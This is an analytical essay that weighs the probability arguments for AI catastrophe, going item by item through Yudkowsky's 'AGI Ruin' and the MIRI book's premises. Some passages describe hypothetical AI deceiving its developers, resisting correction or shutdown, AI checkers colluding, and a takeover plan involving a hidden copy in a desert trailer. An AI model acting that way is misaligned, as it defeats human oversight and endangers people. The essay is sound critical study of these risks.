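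Soares thought alignment was too hard to solve in the time between one team getting a dangerous system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't claim it was harder than anything people have ever solved. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that your code won't have bugs. He also expected developers to deploy systems with obvious faults, for example because a government already had a copy and was using it more recklessly. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem.

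On disempowerment, Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. A system that could design lethal nanomachines would not need to cause smaller disasters first. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. His example was the coronavirus pandemic, which cost $10 trillion and which he predicted wouldn't even persuade governments to end research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought an AI was unlikely to kill 50 million people and then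 fail to kill the rest.

Carlsmith told Soares that he was already thinking about revising his disempowerment figure, because a world with that much damage might be close to losing control altogether. Raising that figure from 40 to 80 percent would increase his total from 5.1 to 10.3 percent. That would be enough to explain his 2022 revision, although he may have changed other figures instead.

Soares's numbers don't reach 95 percent either. If the systems are feasible by 2070, his other five premises give 81 percent. His figures for a shorter version of the argument, 85, 95 and 95 percent, give 77 percent overall, or 90 percent if the systems are feasible. He thought all these results were too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises leave out and partly because he distrusted multiplying probabilities across stages.

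### Working backward from 95 percent

If an argument has n equally probable steps and its conclusion has probability C, each step needs a probability equal to the nth root of C. For a conclusion at 95 percent with six steps, each step needs 0.95^(1/6), or 99.1 percent. Assuming that somebody builds superintelligence removes the feasibility and incentives premises, which leaves four steps.

| Probability of catastrophe | Needed for each of six steps | Needed for each of four steps |
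|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The steps don't have to be equally probable. When all of them are close to certain, the doubts roughly add up, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion allows about five percentage points of doubt in total. Someone who gives developers a 3 percent chance of solving alignment in time has about two points left for all the other steps. Combining two steps into one doesn't increase the total doubt allowed, because the combined step includes the doubts about both.

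A conclusion can't be more probable than any step it requires, so if you put a required step at 80 percent, your conclusion can't go above 80 percent, however confident you are about the other steps. To justify a higher number, you would have to show that the step isn't required. Suppose AI systems have an 80 percent chance of seeking power, and catastrophe is certain if they do. For catastrophe to be 95 percent likely overall, it would need to have a 75 percent chance of happening even if they didn't seek power, since 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95. That would take a separate argument, perhaps about people misusing the systems or about harmful side effects.

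Thorstad's paper gives no probabilities to put into these formulas. He explained in a forum comment that he omits such numbers when his arguments don't give adequate grounds for them. But the formulas show that a 95 percent conclusion is much easier to undermine than Carlsmith's 5 percent. To lower Carlsmith's figure through the power-seeking premise, a critic has to show that the premise's probability is below 65 percent. A critic of a 95 percent conclusion need only show that nobody has good grounds for giving one of the required steps a probability above 95 percent.

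### When one failure is enough

It would be easy to conclude that nearly every advanced AI system must have a strong tendency to take over. But Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is about some systems, and developers will probably deploy many. If each of n systems has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

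If each of ten systems has a 30 percent tendency to take over, the chance that all ten behave is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 97 percent, even though most of the systems are harmless. With a hundred systems, a tendency of only 3 percent in each would make the chance of catastrophe about 95 percent. A high-confidence conclusion can come from either a near-universal tendency to take over or a modest tendency repeated across many systems.

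The repeated route depends heavily on the ten systems failing independently. If they are copies of one model in the same circumstances, they will all behave or all fail, and the probability that at least one fails stays at 30 percent. If there is a 3 percent chance that they are effectively copies, and they are otherwise independent, that probability falls from 97 to about 95 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, it falls to about 64 percent.

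Systems don't have to be copies to fail together. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and we think there is a 50 percent chance that it works perfectly and a 50 percent chance that it leaves each system with a 60 percent tendency to take over. The average tendency is still 30 percent. With ten systems, the probability of catastrophe is just under 50 percent, because none will fail if the method works and at least one is almost sure to fail if it doesn't. Adding another thousand systems wouldn't raise the probability above 50 percent.

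Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. Carlsmith expected many developers, some much less careful than others, which makes it less likely that they would all succeed. But if MIRI is right that nobody can choose an AI's goals with present methods, every developer who uses those methods has the problem. If MIRI is wrong, many of them might avoid it. Anyone who argues for near-certain catastrophe on this ground therefore has to be nearly certain that MIRI is right about the methods, because counting more systems adds little to the probability.

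The calculation also assumes that a single failure is enough for catastrophe, which is true only if the attempt at takeover succeeds. Suppose each of ten independent systems has a 30 percent chance of trying, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 26 percent. If people permanently stopped deploying such systems after the first failed attempt, it would be just under 10 percent. For a superintelligence that almost always wins, the probability would again be close to 97 percent. Attempts could also help one another, since Carlsmith's disempowerment premise is about the combined effect of many systems, and no single system has to defeat humanity alone.

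### Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky objects that calculations like Carlsmith's can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose numbers not too far from 50 percent. Six steps at 50 percent give about 1.6 percent, and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided up the argument.

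If Soares is right, agreement among people who use the same premises is weaker evidence than it seems. Rohin Shah reported in his Alignment Newsletter that he entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later adjusted to about 4. Two people might get similar answers because they judge the risk similarly, or because they are both reluctant to choose extreme numbers.

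Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account, but people often don't adjust enough for those steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening; if not, each has a 10 percent chance. At the start, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying those four probabilities gives about 6 percent. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step rises to 82 percent. If that happens too, the third has an 89 percent chance, and the fourth then has a 90 percent chance. The correct product is 33 percent, more than five times the result without these adjustments.

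Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes the earlier ones, so in principle he avoided this mistake. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine properly what we would believe if the earlier premises turned out to be true, and that people may be reluctant to give any single premise a high probability. He also conceded that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, though he doubted that such cases accounted for anything close to half of the risk.

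Carlsmith's main answer was that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. It is fair to multiply probabilities if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An argument with very few steps can also hide requirements that a longer one would reveal. Carlsmith thought three steps were close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to deal with it. He gave these steps probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is a weak independent check, because he was used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares's estimates were 69 percent with six premises and 77 percent with three. As he had guessed, the longer version gave the lower number, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between his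 estimates and Carlsmith's.

Soares also suggested splitting survival, rather than catastrophe, into conditions that must all hold. In his illustration, people survive until 2070 only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which he did not present as his own estimates, leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Multiplying moderate probabilities makes survival look unlikely here, just as it made catastrophe look unlikely before.

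Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If meeting all three conditions guaranteed survival, and missing any of them still left a 30 percent chance, the chance of survival would be about 46 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy can therefore exaggerate the danger as easily as hide it, depending on which outcome a writer divides into stages.

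Correcting the fallacy cannot raise the probability of the conclusion above that of the first step. In the example with four steps, taking the earlier steps into account raised the answer from 6 to 33 percent, but nothing we learned about the later steps could have raised it above the first step's 50 percent. For someone who assumes that superintelligence gets built, the first uncertain step is whether its developers fail to align it. A 95 percent probability of catastrophe then requires that failure to be at least 95 percent likely, unless an aligned superintelligence would also be very dangerous.

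## Step by step through “AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities”

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) has 43 numbered items about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across fields as people do, would kill everyone. It also has three preliminary items, numbered −3 to −1. Yudkowsky called it a poorly organized list of rants. Only items −3 and 24 mention convergence by name, so we have to work out whether most of the others depend on it.

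Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success in item −2. He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. His thesis is that developers using present techniques aren't on course to achieve even that. He adds in item −1 that alignment isn't impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

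### The premise that item −3 leaves out

In item −3, Yudkowsky assumes that readers already know what instrumental convergence is and why it is true, and he tells everyone else to find a different introduction. He never states the claim, so readers have to supply their own version. Someone who learned the idea from Arbital will supply the best-plan claim, while someone who learned it from Bostrom may supply the usefulness claim and infer the pursuit claim from it. None of these claims is strong enough to show that everyone dies.

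In the revised version on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky does claim that an AGI that isn't nice is "very likely to want to disempower and wipe out humanity, given the opportunity". By "isn't nice" he means that it doesn't ultimately care about human welfare.

The revised version lists its last update as May 21, 2025, but gives no original publication date. Its introduction cites a March 2024 CNN story about a report for the State Department, so the introduction can't have taken its present form before then. Some of the wording may be older, because a closing note credits additions from another Yudkowsky essay, "So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition". The sentence is good evidence of what he believed by May 2025, but only indirect evidence of what he expected readers to know in 2022.

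This is a catastrophic pursuit claim because it predicts that a system would want to wipe out humanity. Its reference class is narrow, covering only AGIs that don't care about people and have an opportunity to act. "AGI Ruin" calls this outcome "very likely" but gives no number for the share of such AGIs that would want it.

Yudkowsky supports the claim with the example of a paperclip maximizer, which could make more paperclips by using the atoms in your body. This is an argument about the machine's best plan. Extending it to nearly every AGI that doesn't care about people also requires assuming that more matter or security could help achieve most of their goals, and that the systems would pursue those goals without much restraint. Both assumptions are plausible for a system whose goal is to get as much of something as possible, but less plausible for one with a small task to finish.

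### Which claim each item needs

The table shows the weakest convergence claim that the argument in each group of items needs. "None" means the argument could be sound even if power were useless to AI systems.

| Items | Argument | Weakest claim needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4–9 | AI will far exceed human abilities, many developers will be able to build it, and a weak, safe system won't stop them | None |
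| 3 | Running an unaligned system at a dangerous level kills everybody, so developers get one try | Catastrophic pursuit by nearly all unaligned systems at that level |
| 10–12, 15 | Good behavior learned in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones | None |
| 13, 14, 31 | Deception and takeover may not appear until a system is capable enough to benefit from them | Pursuit by misaligned systems that expect to succeed |
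| 16, 17 | Training doesn't reliably put the intended goal into a system | None |
| 18–20 | Maximizing reward or human ratings is lethal | Best-plan, for strong optimizers of reward or ratings |
| 21, 22 | Capabilities generalize further than alignment | None |
| 23, 24 | Accepting correction conflicts with effective pursuit of goals | Best-plan, for most goals a capable system might have |
| 25–30, 32, 33, 36 | People can't read an AI's thoughts, check its plans or safely confine it | None |
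| 34, 35 | Superintelligences will cooperate with one another and exclude people | Catastrophic pursuit by nearly all the systems in the group |
| 37–43, in the 2022 list only | AI safety researchers aren't equipped for the problem | None |

### Ability, competition and the first critical try

In item 2, Yudkowsky describes how a sufficiently intelligent system could kill everyone. It gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. He says such a system would do something like this "if it didn't want to not do that", which treats killing everyone as the default. The claim about ability doesn't depend on that default, because a system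 could be able to do all this and have no reason to.

Items 4 to 7 are about competition. Yudkowsky argues that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. The first would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example is burning every GPU, the chips that AI systems run on. A system weak enough to be harmless couldn't do this, so developers have to align a dangerous one. This argument explains why somebody would build such a system, but not why it would destroy the world if it were unaligned. Item 9 has a similar gap. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AGI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its designers actively prevent it. Physics makes meltdown the default for the core, but a convergence claim would have to establish that catastrophe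 is the default for AI.

These items rely on a claim in item 3. Yudkowsky says there that unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody on Earth, so developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". His examples of a dangerous level all describe abilities, such as a system being able to hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Concluding that such a system would kill everybody, and not just that it could, requires a catastrophic pursuit claim. That claim has to cover nearly all unaligned systems at that level, because if a third of them left people alone, the first critical failure would often be survivable.

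Yudkowsky's low standard for alignment complicates this. If an aligned system is one that leaves survivors, then an unaligned system kills everyone by definition, and item 3 doesn't rely on any convergence claim. But item 3 then gives no reason to expect an unaligned system. The items about training would have to show that developers who miss their intended goal usually get a system that kills everyone, rather than one that is merely odd or disappointing, and this would require the same catastrophic pursuit claim.

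In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts something close to item 3. He agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. He also thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering people, possibly in an abrupt coup. Losing control is a weaker outcome than everyone's death, but Christiano's view still goes further than the claim that power would be useful to these systems.

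Christiano disagrees mainly about how people would arrive at that situation. Before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects other systems to have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. Aligned systems could then reduce the danger without a single pivotal act, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and using up opportunities that an unaligned system would need to grow explosively. He also accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, with the claim that they can't learn about alignment from earlier failures, which he rejects. Yudkowsky says in item 3 that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, but whether it helps depends on the items that follow.

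### Problems that wait until an AI can win

Yudkowsky's example in item 13 is a system that changes its behavior to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. Lacking other information, he guesses that this is the median problem of superintelligence in order of appearance. If so, about half of these problems will first appear after systems begin to deceive people.

In item 14, Yudkowsky says that a system seriously considers killing and replacing its programmers only when it expects to succeed and sees little benefit in waiting another month. This item relies on a pursuit claim about misaligned systems that expect to win, and on there being enough of those systems for the problem to matter. It doesn't require most systems to behave this way, because Yudkowsky says only that such problems "could" first appear when AI is already fully dangerous.

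If he is right, good behavior in a weaker system is little evidence that it is safe. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a system would take over once it could. If such a system would pass our tests 99 percent of the time, and a safe one would always pass, then passing lowers the probability only to 49.7 percent. But for the same reason, it is hard for observation to raise the probability. Someone who puts it at 95 percent before the system can take over has to get most of that confidence from theory.

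Item 31 adds that an intelligent system can choose its outputs to hide its abilities and intentions. This needs no convergence claim because it is about what a system can do, but it matters here only if systems would have a motive to hide these things.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people die whether or not there were other problems, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. This is a good answer to item 13, because an honest system could help its developers find its other faults. It works less well against item 14, because a system might honestly report that it has no plan to take over, then form one when its situation changes.

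Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, since developers constantly train AI to do impressive things and training would select against systems that held back. But training on the quality of the work wouldn't select against a system that did impressive work and hid only its goals.

### What a system would do for its reward

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts it to improve its score on some measure of performance. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't produce a system that wants to improve the score, just as natural selection for reproductive success didn't produce people who want to leave as many descendants as possible. In items 18 to 20, he considers what would happen if it did.

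In item 18, he says that a system can get high ratings from people by doing what they want, or by deceiving or replacing them. Item 19 makes a similar point about sensors, since no one knows of a webcam image that would guarantee that everyone outside the frame is safe. In item 20, he says that human raters make predictable mistakes, which a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn. In each case he concludes that a sufficiently powerful optimizer of the ratings or sensor readings would kill people, because its best plan is to get permanent control of whatever produces them.

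For this conclusion to follow, a lethal way to get a high score must exist and be better than the harmless ones, which depends partly on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose a system's only goal is to have its reward button pressed on as many days as possible. If it cooperates, its operators will press the button on 90 percent of days for 50 years, or about 16,400 days. If it seizes the button, it gets a reward every day for 1,000 years, or 365,000 days, but if it tries and fails, it gets nothing. Seizing the button is the better plan if it has more than about a 4.5 percent chance of working. If the system's goal is only to get today's reward, seizing the button is better only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of working today.

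Christiano largely agrees about a strong optimizer with a long horizon. He thinks there is probably no reward function developers can use that people would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize. He is more hopeful about training in which the source of the reward gets smarter along with the system. The best-plan claim is about a fixed reward, so it wouldn't automatically apply to such training.

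He also agrees with item 16 that training a system to maximize a reward generally doesn't make it want the reward. Items 18 to 20 therefore help the argument only if a system does learn to want its reward. If it learns to want something else, Yudkowsky needs a claim about whatever goals training produces, which returns the argument to item 3.

Christiano makes part of such a claim himself. He writes that, at some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motivations would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence over the world. This is a pursuit claim, but only about keeping influence.

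Commenters on Christiano's essay also argued about item 19. One objected that people routinely come to care about real dogs and real friends, not just their own sensations, so a learning process can produce values about the outside world. Another replied that nobody chose what those people would care about, while developers need to choose what an AI cares about. The reply is right that developers need this control, but the example still shows that wanting reward isn't the only likely result of training with it. The lethal plan that would be best for a reward maximizer may therefore not be best for the system that developers end up with.

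### Goals that fail outside training

Items 10 to 12 and 15 are about the move from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Developers have to train a system where mistakes are harmless and rely on its good behavior carrying over to situations where mistakes are fatal, because they can't let it kill people and then correct it. In item 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects abilities to carry over better than goals. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may behave perfectly throughout training, which leaves the goal uncorrected.

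None of these items relies on a convergence claim, because a system could come out of training with a goal that nobody intended and still have no use for power. The items concern how many systems will be AGIs that don't care about people.

In item 22, Yudkowsky says that general intelligence has a relatively simple core that training will find, producing a powerful optimizer. This is his reason to expect systems that can find their best plan and act on it, and the best-plan claim predicts behavior only for such systems. If item 22 is wrong, the best-plan claim could be true of ideal agents but be of little use for predicting how trained networks behave.

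Yudkowsky's main evidence about goals is the comparison with human evolution. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, attacks this analogy in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope was responding to a podcast interview, but Yudkowsky used many of the same arguments there as in “AGI Ruin”.

Pope argues that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its reward circuits, not people's values directly. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. Gradient descent acts directly on a network's cognition, and an advanced AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still in training. Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would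 quite likely have had both traits, at least within the present range of human behavior.

Yudkowsky anticipated objections of this kind in item 15. He wrote that people would find reasons why the lesson of evolution doesn't carry over to gradient descent, and that they would be ignoring the only known case of an outside process producing general intelligence, in which he says alignment broke. But a single case can show only that optimizing for a result may fail to produce a desire for it, not how often that happens under a different process, which a 95 percent conclusion depends on.

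Pope also gives a simpler explanation of why people like ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of human desires diverging from what evolution selected for. Eating something sweet and fatty triggers a reward, and people then seek out more of it. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He concedes that this isn't easy, and item 20 gives one reason. If human raters make systematic mistakes, developers will sometimes reward bad actions without knowing it.

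Pope's argument about the range of possible minds concerns which minds belong in the reference class. In the interview, Yudkowsky pictured possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replies that the minds developers could build soon fill a very small part of that space, because developers use similar learning methods and train mostly on human writing. He cites research in which an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers could learn while changing only 40 of them. He also points out that people can join parts of separately trained networks.

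These results are a reason to doubt item 33, where Yudkowsky calls AI utterly alien. They are weaker evidence about goals, because two systems can represent the world similarly and still have different goals. Still, Pope is right that the share of all possible minds that would want to kill us isn't the number we need.

Item 32 is a narrower version of the same disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to imitate human writing can't make it powerful unless the AI contains an inner intelligence that works out what people would write. Christiano replied that imitation might have about a 50-50 chance of being competitive when AI becomes transformative. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that imitation can produce powerful systems, but expected it eventually to produce one that has its own goals and imitates people to achieve them.

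Christiano answered that the timing matters. A system may plan because it is imitating people who plan. Another may have a plan of its own and imitate people to carry it out. The convergence claims apply much more naturally to the second kind, and Christiano thought the language models of 2022 were clearly the first. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results rather than for resembling human text, so his description may no longer fit.

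### Convergence as an obstacle to correction

A corrigible system lets its operators correct it, retrain it or shut it down. If developers could build one, they could fix a bad goal after discovering it, and having only one try, as item 3 claims, would matter much less.

In item 23, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for a system that reasons about consequences, because you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. Like the example of the coffee robot's off switch, this reason supports only the usefulness claim. Yudkowsky needs the best-plan claim to say that a capable system's reasoning works against corrigibility, because that claim holds that the system's best plan for most goals includes keeping people from interfering.

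He makes this explicit in item 24, which compares two approaches. The first is to build a system that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that it doesn't need correcting. He thinks human values are too complicated for developers to get this right on the first try, an objection that doesn't rely on a convergence claim. The second is to build a corrigible system, which has to refrain from killing us and taking over the galaxies despite a "convergent incentive" to do so.

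He compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it has grasped the general rules, and then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in training, but he expects it to fail on unfamiliar problems. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, by another writer, reduces the point to a conflict between corrigibility and self-preservation. This version is easier to accept than the original because a system that prefers to keep running is much less alarming than one with an incentive to take the galaxies.

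The analogy works only if resisting correction follows from planning well in the way that 222 + 222 = 444 follows from the rules of arithmetic. The sum is the same whatever anyone wants, but whether resistance is part of the best plan depends on the system's goal. A system that puts enough weight on its operators' instructions could shut down without making a mistake. The best-plan claim allows for such exceptions, so Yudkowsky has to show that training won't produce such a system, or that it won't stay that way as it becomes more capable.

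One of his reasons is that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to bring it about. Christiano says this isn't much evidence, because society has put very little effort into the problem and he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Pope's view of training suggests another reply. He argues that how well a model learns a tendency depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it, and there are many examples of people overseeing AI and of chatbots acting helpfully. Accepting correction might then be a well-practiced habit rather than a single strange exception, though this doesn't show that the habit would survive in a superintelligence.

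### Many superintelligences at once

In item 34, Yudkowsky argues against relying on several AI systems to keep one another in check. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because humans can't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so can't take part in their agreements.

This requires nearly all the systems to be indifferent to people. If one of the 20 cared about humanity and had something to offer the others, it could bargain for our survival. If each system independently had a 95 percent chance of being indifferent, the chance that all 20 were would be only about 36 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require a chance of about 99.7 percent for each system. The chance that all 20 were indifferent could be much higher if every developer used the same faulty methods, as in the earlier calculation about systems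 that fail together.

In item 35, Yudkowsky considers using one AI to check another. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. If the checker can verify the designer's commitments, the two AIs could agree to let the dangerous design through and divide the universe between them. The example assumes that both AIs have unlimited goals. It shows how two systems that would pursue catastrophic power could work together, but not that developers would end up with two such systems.

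Christiano thinks early systems would be too messy to read one another's code in this way, and would have to judge one another by behavior, much as people do. He also says realistic proposals don't depend on the systems wanting to check each other. Developers could use gradient descent to select whichever checker raises the most convincing objections, so a checker that colluded would lose to one that didn't. Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that the systems would want to cooperate and that such selection wouldn't stop them. Christiano says he may have misread item 35, which might be a response to weaker proposals.

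More generally, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about convergent incentives too sloppy to reach correct conclusions, and the resulting assertions "wildly overconfident". He gives no argument for most of his disagreements, including this one. But the criticism fits Yudkowsky's use of "incentive" in item 24, where he moves from what would benefit a system to what developers should expect it to do.

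### If power is merely useful

Most of the list still holds if we grant only the usefulness claim. AI could far exceed human abilities, competition could push developers to build it, and training could give it goals that nobody intended. People might be unable to read its thoughts or check its plans.

Item 3 would no longer follow, because a system that could benefit from killing everybody might not do it. Without item 3, items 4 to 7 would give no reason to fear that some other developer will destroy the world. Items 13 and 14 would describe when a takeover attempt would appear if there were one. Items 18 to 20 would show that harmful ways of getting reward exist, and item 23 would show that shutting a system down usually stops it from finishing its task. Items 34 and 35 would explain how hostile systems might cooperate, but there would be no reason to expect hostile systems. There would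 still be a serious case for caution, since nobody would know what a very powerful machine was going to do, but it wouldn't come close to showing that doom is nearly certain.

The smallest repair to the argument is to use the claim in MIRI's version, but only for systems that don't care about people and could win while giving up little. Suppose 99 percent of those systems would take over and kill everyone. For a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance that developers build such a system would then have to be at least 96 percent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is therefore about what training produces. Yudkowsky addresses that in items 10 to 12, 15 to 17, 21 and 22. Those items need no convergence claim, and his evidence in them relies heavily on the single case of human evolution.

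The restriction also leaves out systems that care about people a little. That might be enough, because Yudkowsky counts any survivors as success. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system with access to the rest would give up almost nothing by letting people keep theirs. To rule this out, he has to show that training would leave a system with practically no concern for human survival, or with a concern so distorted that it doesn't help us. For instance, a system that cared about getting high ratings from people might replace them with something that gave higher ratings.

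## Step by step through “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for people who had never heard of “AGI Ruin”. It is only 233 pages long, so the communications team at MIRI put together an online supplement that answers common questions about each chapter. Together they contain an argument with seven premises:

| | Premise | Convergence claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
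| 1 | Training gives a superintelligence many strange preferences that nobody chose | None |
| 2 | Some of them are open-ended, so more resources would always help satisfy them further | None |
| 3 | Keeping people happy, alive and free is not the best way to satisfy any of them | Best-plan |
| 4 | More resources and fewer rivals would help satisfy them | Usefulness |
| 5 | The system finds good plans for satisfying its preferences and carries them out | None |
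| 6 | It can defeat humanity | None |
| 7 | Once it has won, everyone dies | Best-plan if it kills people deliberately, pursuit of rapid growth if they die as a side effect |

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), quotes the book's version of premise 3, that creating a world where humans thrive is "not the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". Yudkowsky and Soares compare creating such a world to making sure a house always contains a prime number of stones. We could do that, but hardly any of our goals give us a reason to. The premise can hold even if people are very useful to the machine, as long as something else would be more useful.

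Thorstad's objection would apply if the argument went straight from premise 4 to a takeover, because many agents leave useful things alone. The other premises supply the missing steps. Under premise 3, the machine loses nothing it values by pushing people aside, and under premise 6, it runs little risk, so taking control is its best plan, not merely a useful one. Premise 5 adds the prediction that it will act on that plan. The result is a catastrophic pursuit claim that covers only superintelligences with the preferences described in the first three premises.

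### From useful strategies to likely actions

The supplement's page on instrumental convergence begins with the example of drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. It then says that many dangerous strategies are "useful for the vast majority of possible terminal goals" (terminal goals are what Bostrom called final goals). This is the usefulness claim, and its reference class is all possible goals. The next sentence says that convergence makes it fairly easy to predict what superintelligences "will do in practice". Near the end, the page lists many hostile actions and concludes that a superintelligence is likely to converge on such actions "regardless of what goals it's ultimately pursuing", because they are useful for almost any goal.

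Taken alone, those sentences repeat Bostrom's inference that an AI would pursue something because it is useful. But in between, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a particular kind of machine. It cares about a hundred, ten thousand or ten million strange things, and happy, living, free people aren't the best way to get any of them. It would like to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, because sharing would leave less for any preference it can never fully satisfy. It prefers plans that are likely to work, which usually means fast plans that leave few decisions to anyone else.

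The authors then imagine what they would do in the machine's position. They would avoid alarming anyone until a copy of the machine was running somewhere hidden, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. They would hire people for small jobs without letting them know about one another, and build factories that could spread across the sea floor. Eventually they would remove humanity's ability to interfere. The machine might have to hurry, because people could build a competing superintelligence at any time.

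The prediction depends on this machine having open-ended preferences, planning competently and being indifferent to people. A machine that wanted only to prove ten particular theorems would have little use for the resources of a second galaxy. One that planned badly might never think of the trailer. A machine that cared deeply about people could understand the advantages of conquest and still not want it. Weaker concern for people might also stop it, depending on how the machine weighed that concern against everything else.

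Yudkowsky and Soares don't explicitly give a separate argument for open-ended preferences, but the machine's large number of preferences makes it more likely that at least one is open-ended. If each preference independently had a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, a machine with 100 preferences would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one open-ended preference, and a machine with 10,000 would almost certainly have one. One may be enough, since the machine can use all its remaining resources on it after satisfying its other preferences.

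The same arithmetic makes some kindness likely, though. If each preference has a one-in-a-million chance of being a concern for human survival, a machine with ten million preferences has a better than 99.99 percent chance of having at least one such concern. The authors could answer that the two kinds of preference aren't equally easy to get. Matter and energy help with almost any open-ended preference, while a preference about people has to take a suitable form to benefit them. That may be true, but then the number and strangeness of the preferences alone can't establish indifference.

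The page ends with a narrower claim. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they wrote "almost any goal", and that a superintelligence that cares deeply about humans is possible. They say the likely outcome looks dire if we race to build superintelligences that "don't care about us one whit". This conditional claim is much easier to defend than the sentence about all goals a few lines earlier, but it leaves open how often developers would end up with such a system. On that question, they say only that current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape.

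### Why the machine would plan

MIRI's “The Problem” defends premise 5 more fully. Long, complicated tasks run into obstacles, so a system that finishes them has to notice the obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. MIRI concludes that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Developers can't simply remove the dangerous behavior, because what looks like power-seeking in one setting is "good hustle" in another.

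This is a good reason to expect useful systems to be persistent, but a weaker reason to expect them to be persistent about everything. Stockfish always plays the strongest move it finds, but it never tries to get a faster processor, because it searches only for moves on a chessboard. MIRI answers that a superintelligence will treat the physical universe as the board. That seems right for a system that runs laboratories and businesses, but less obvious for one that answers questions about them.

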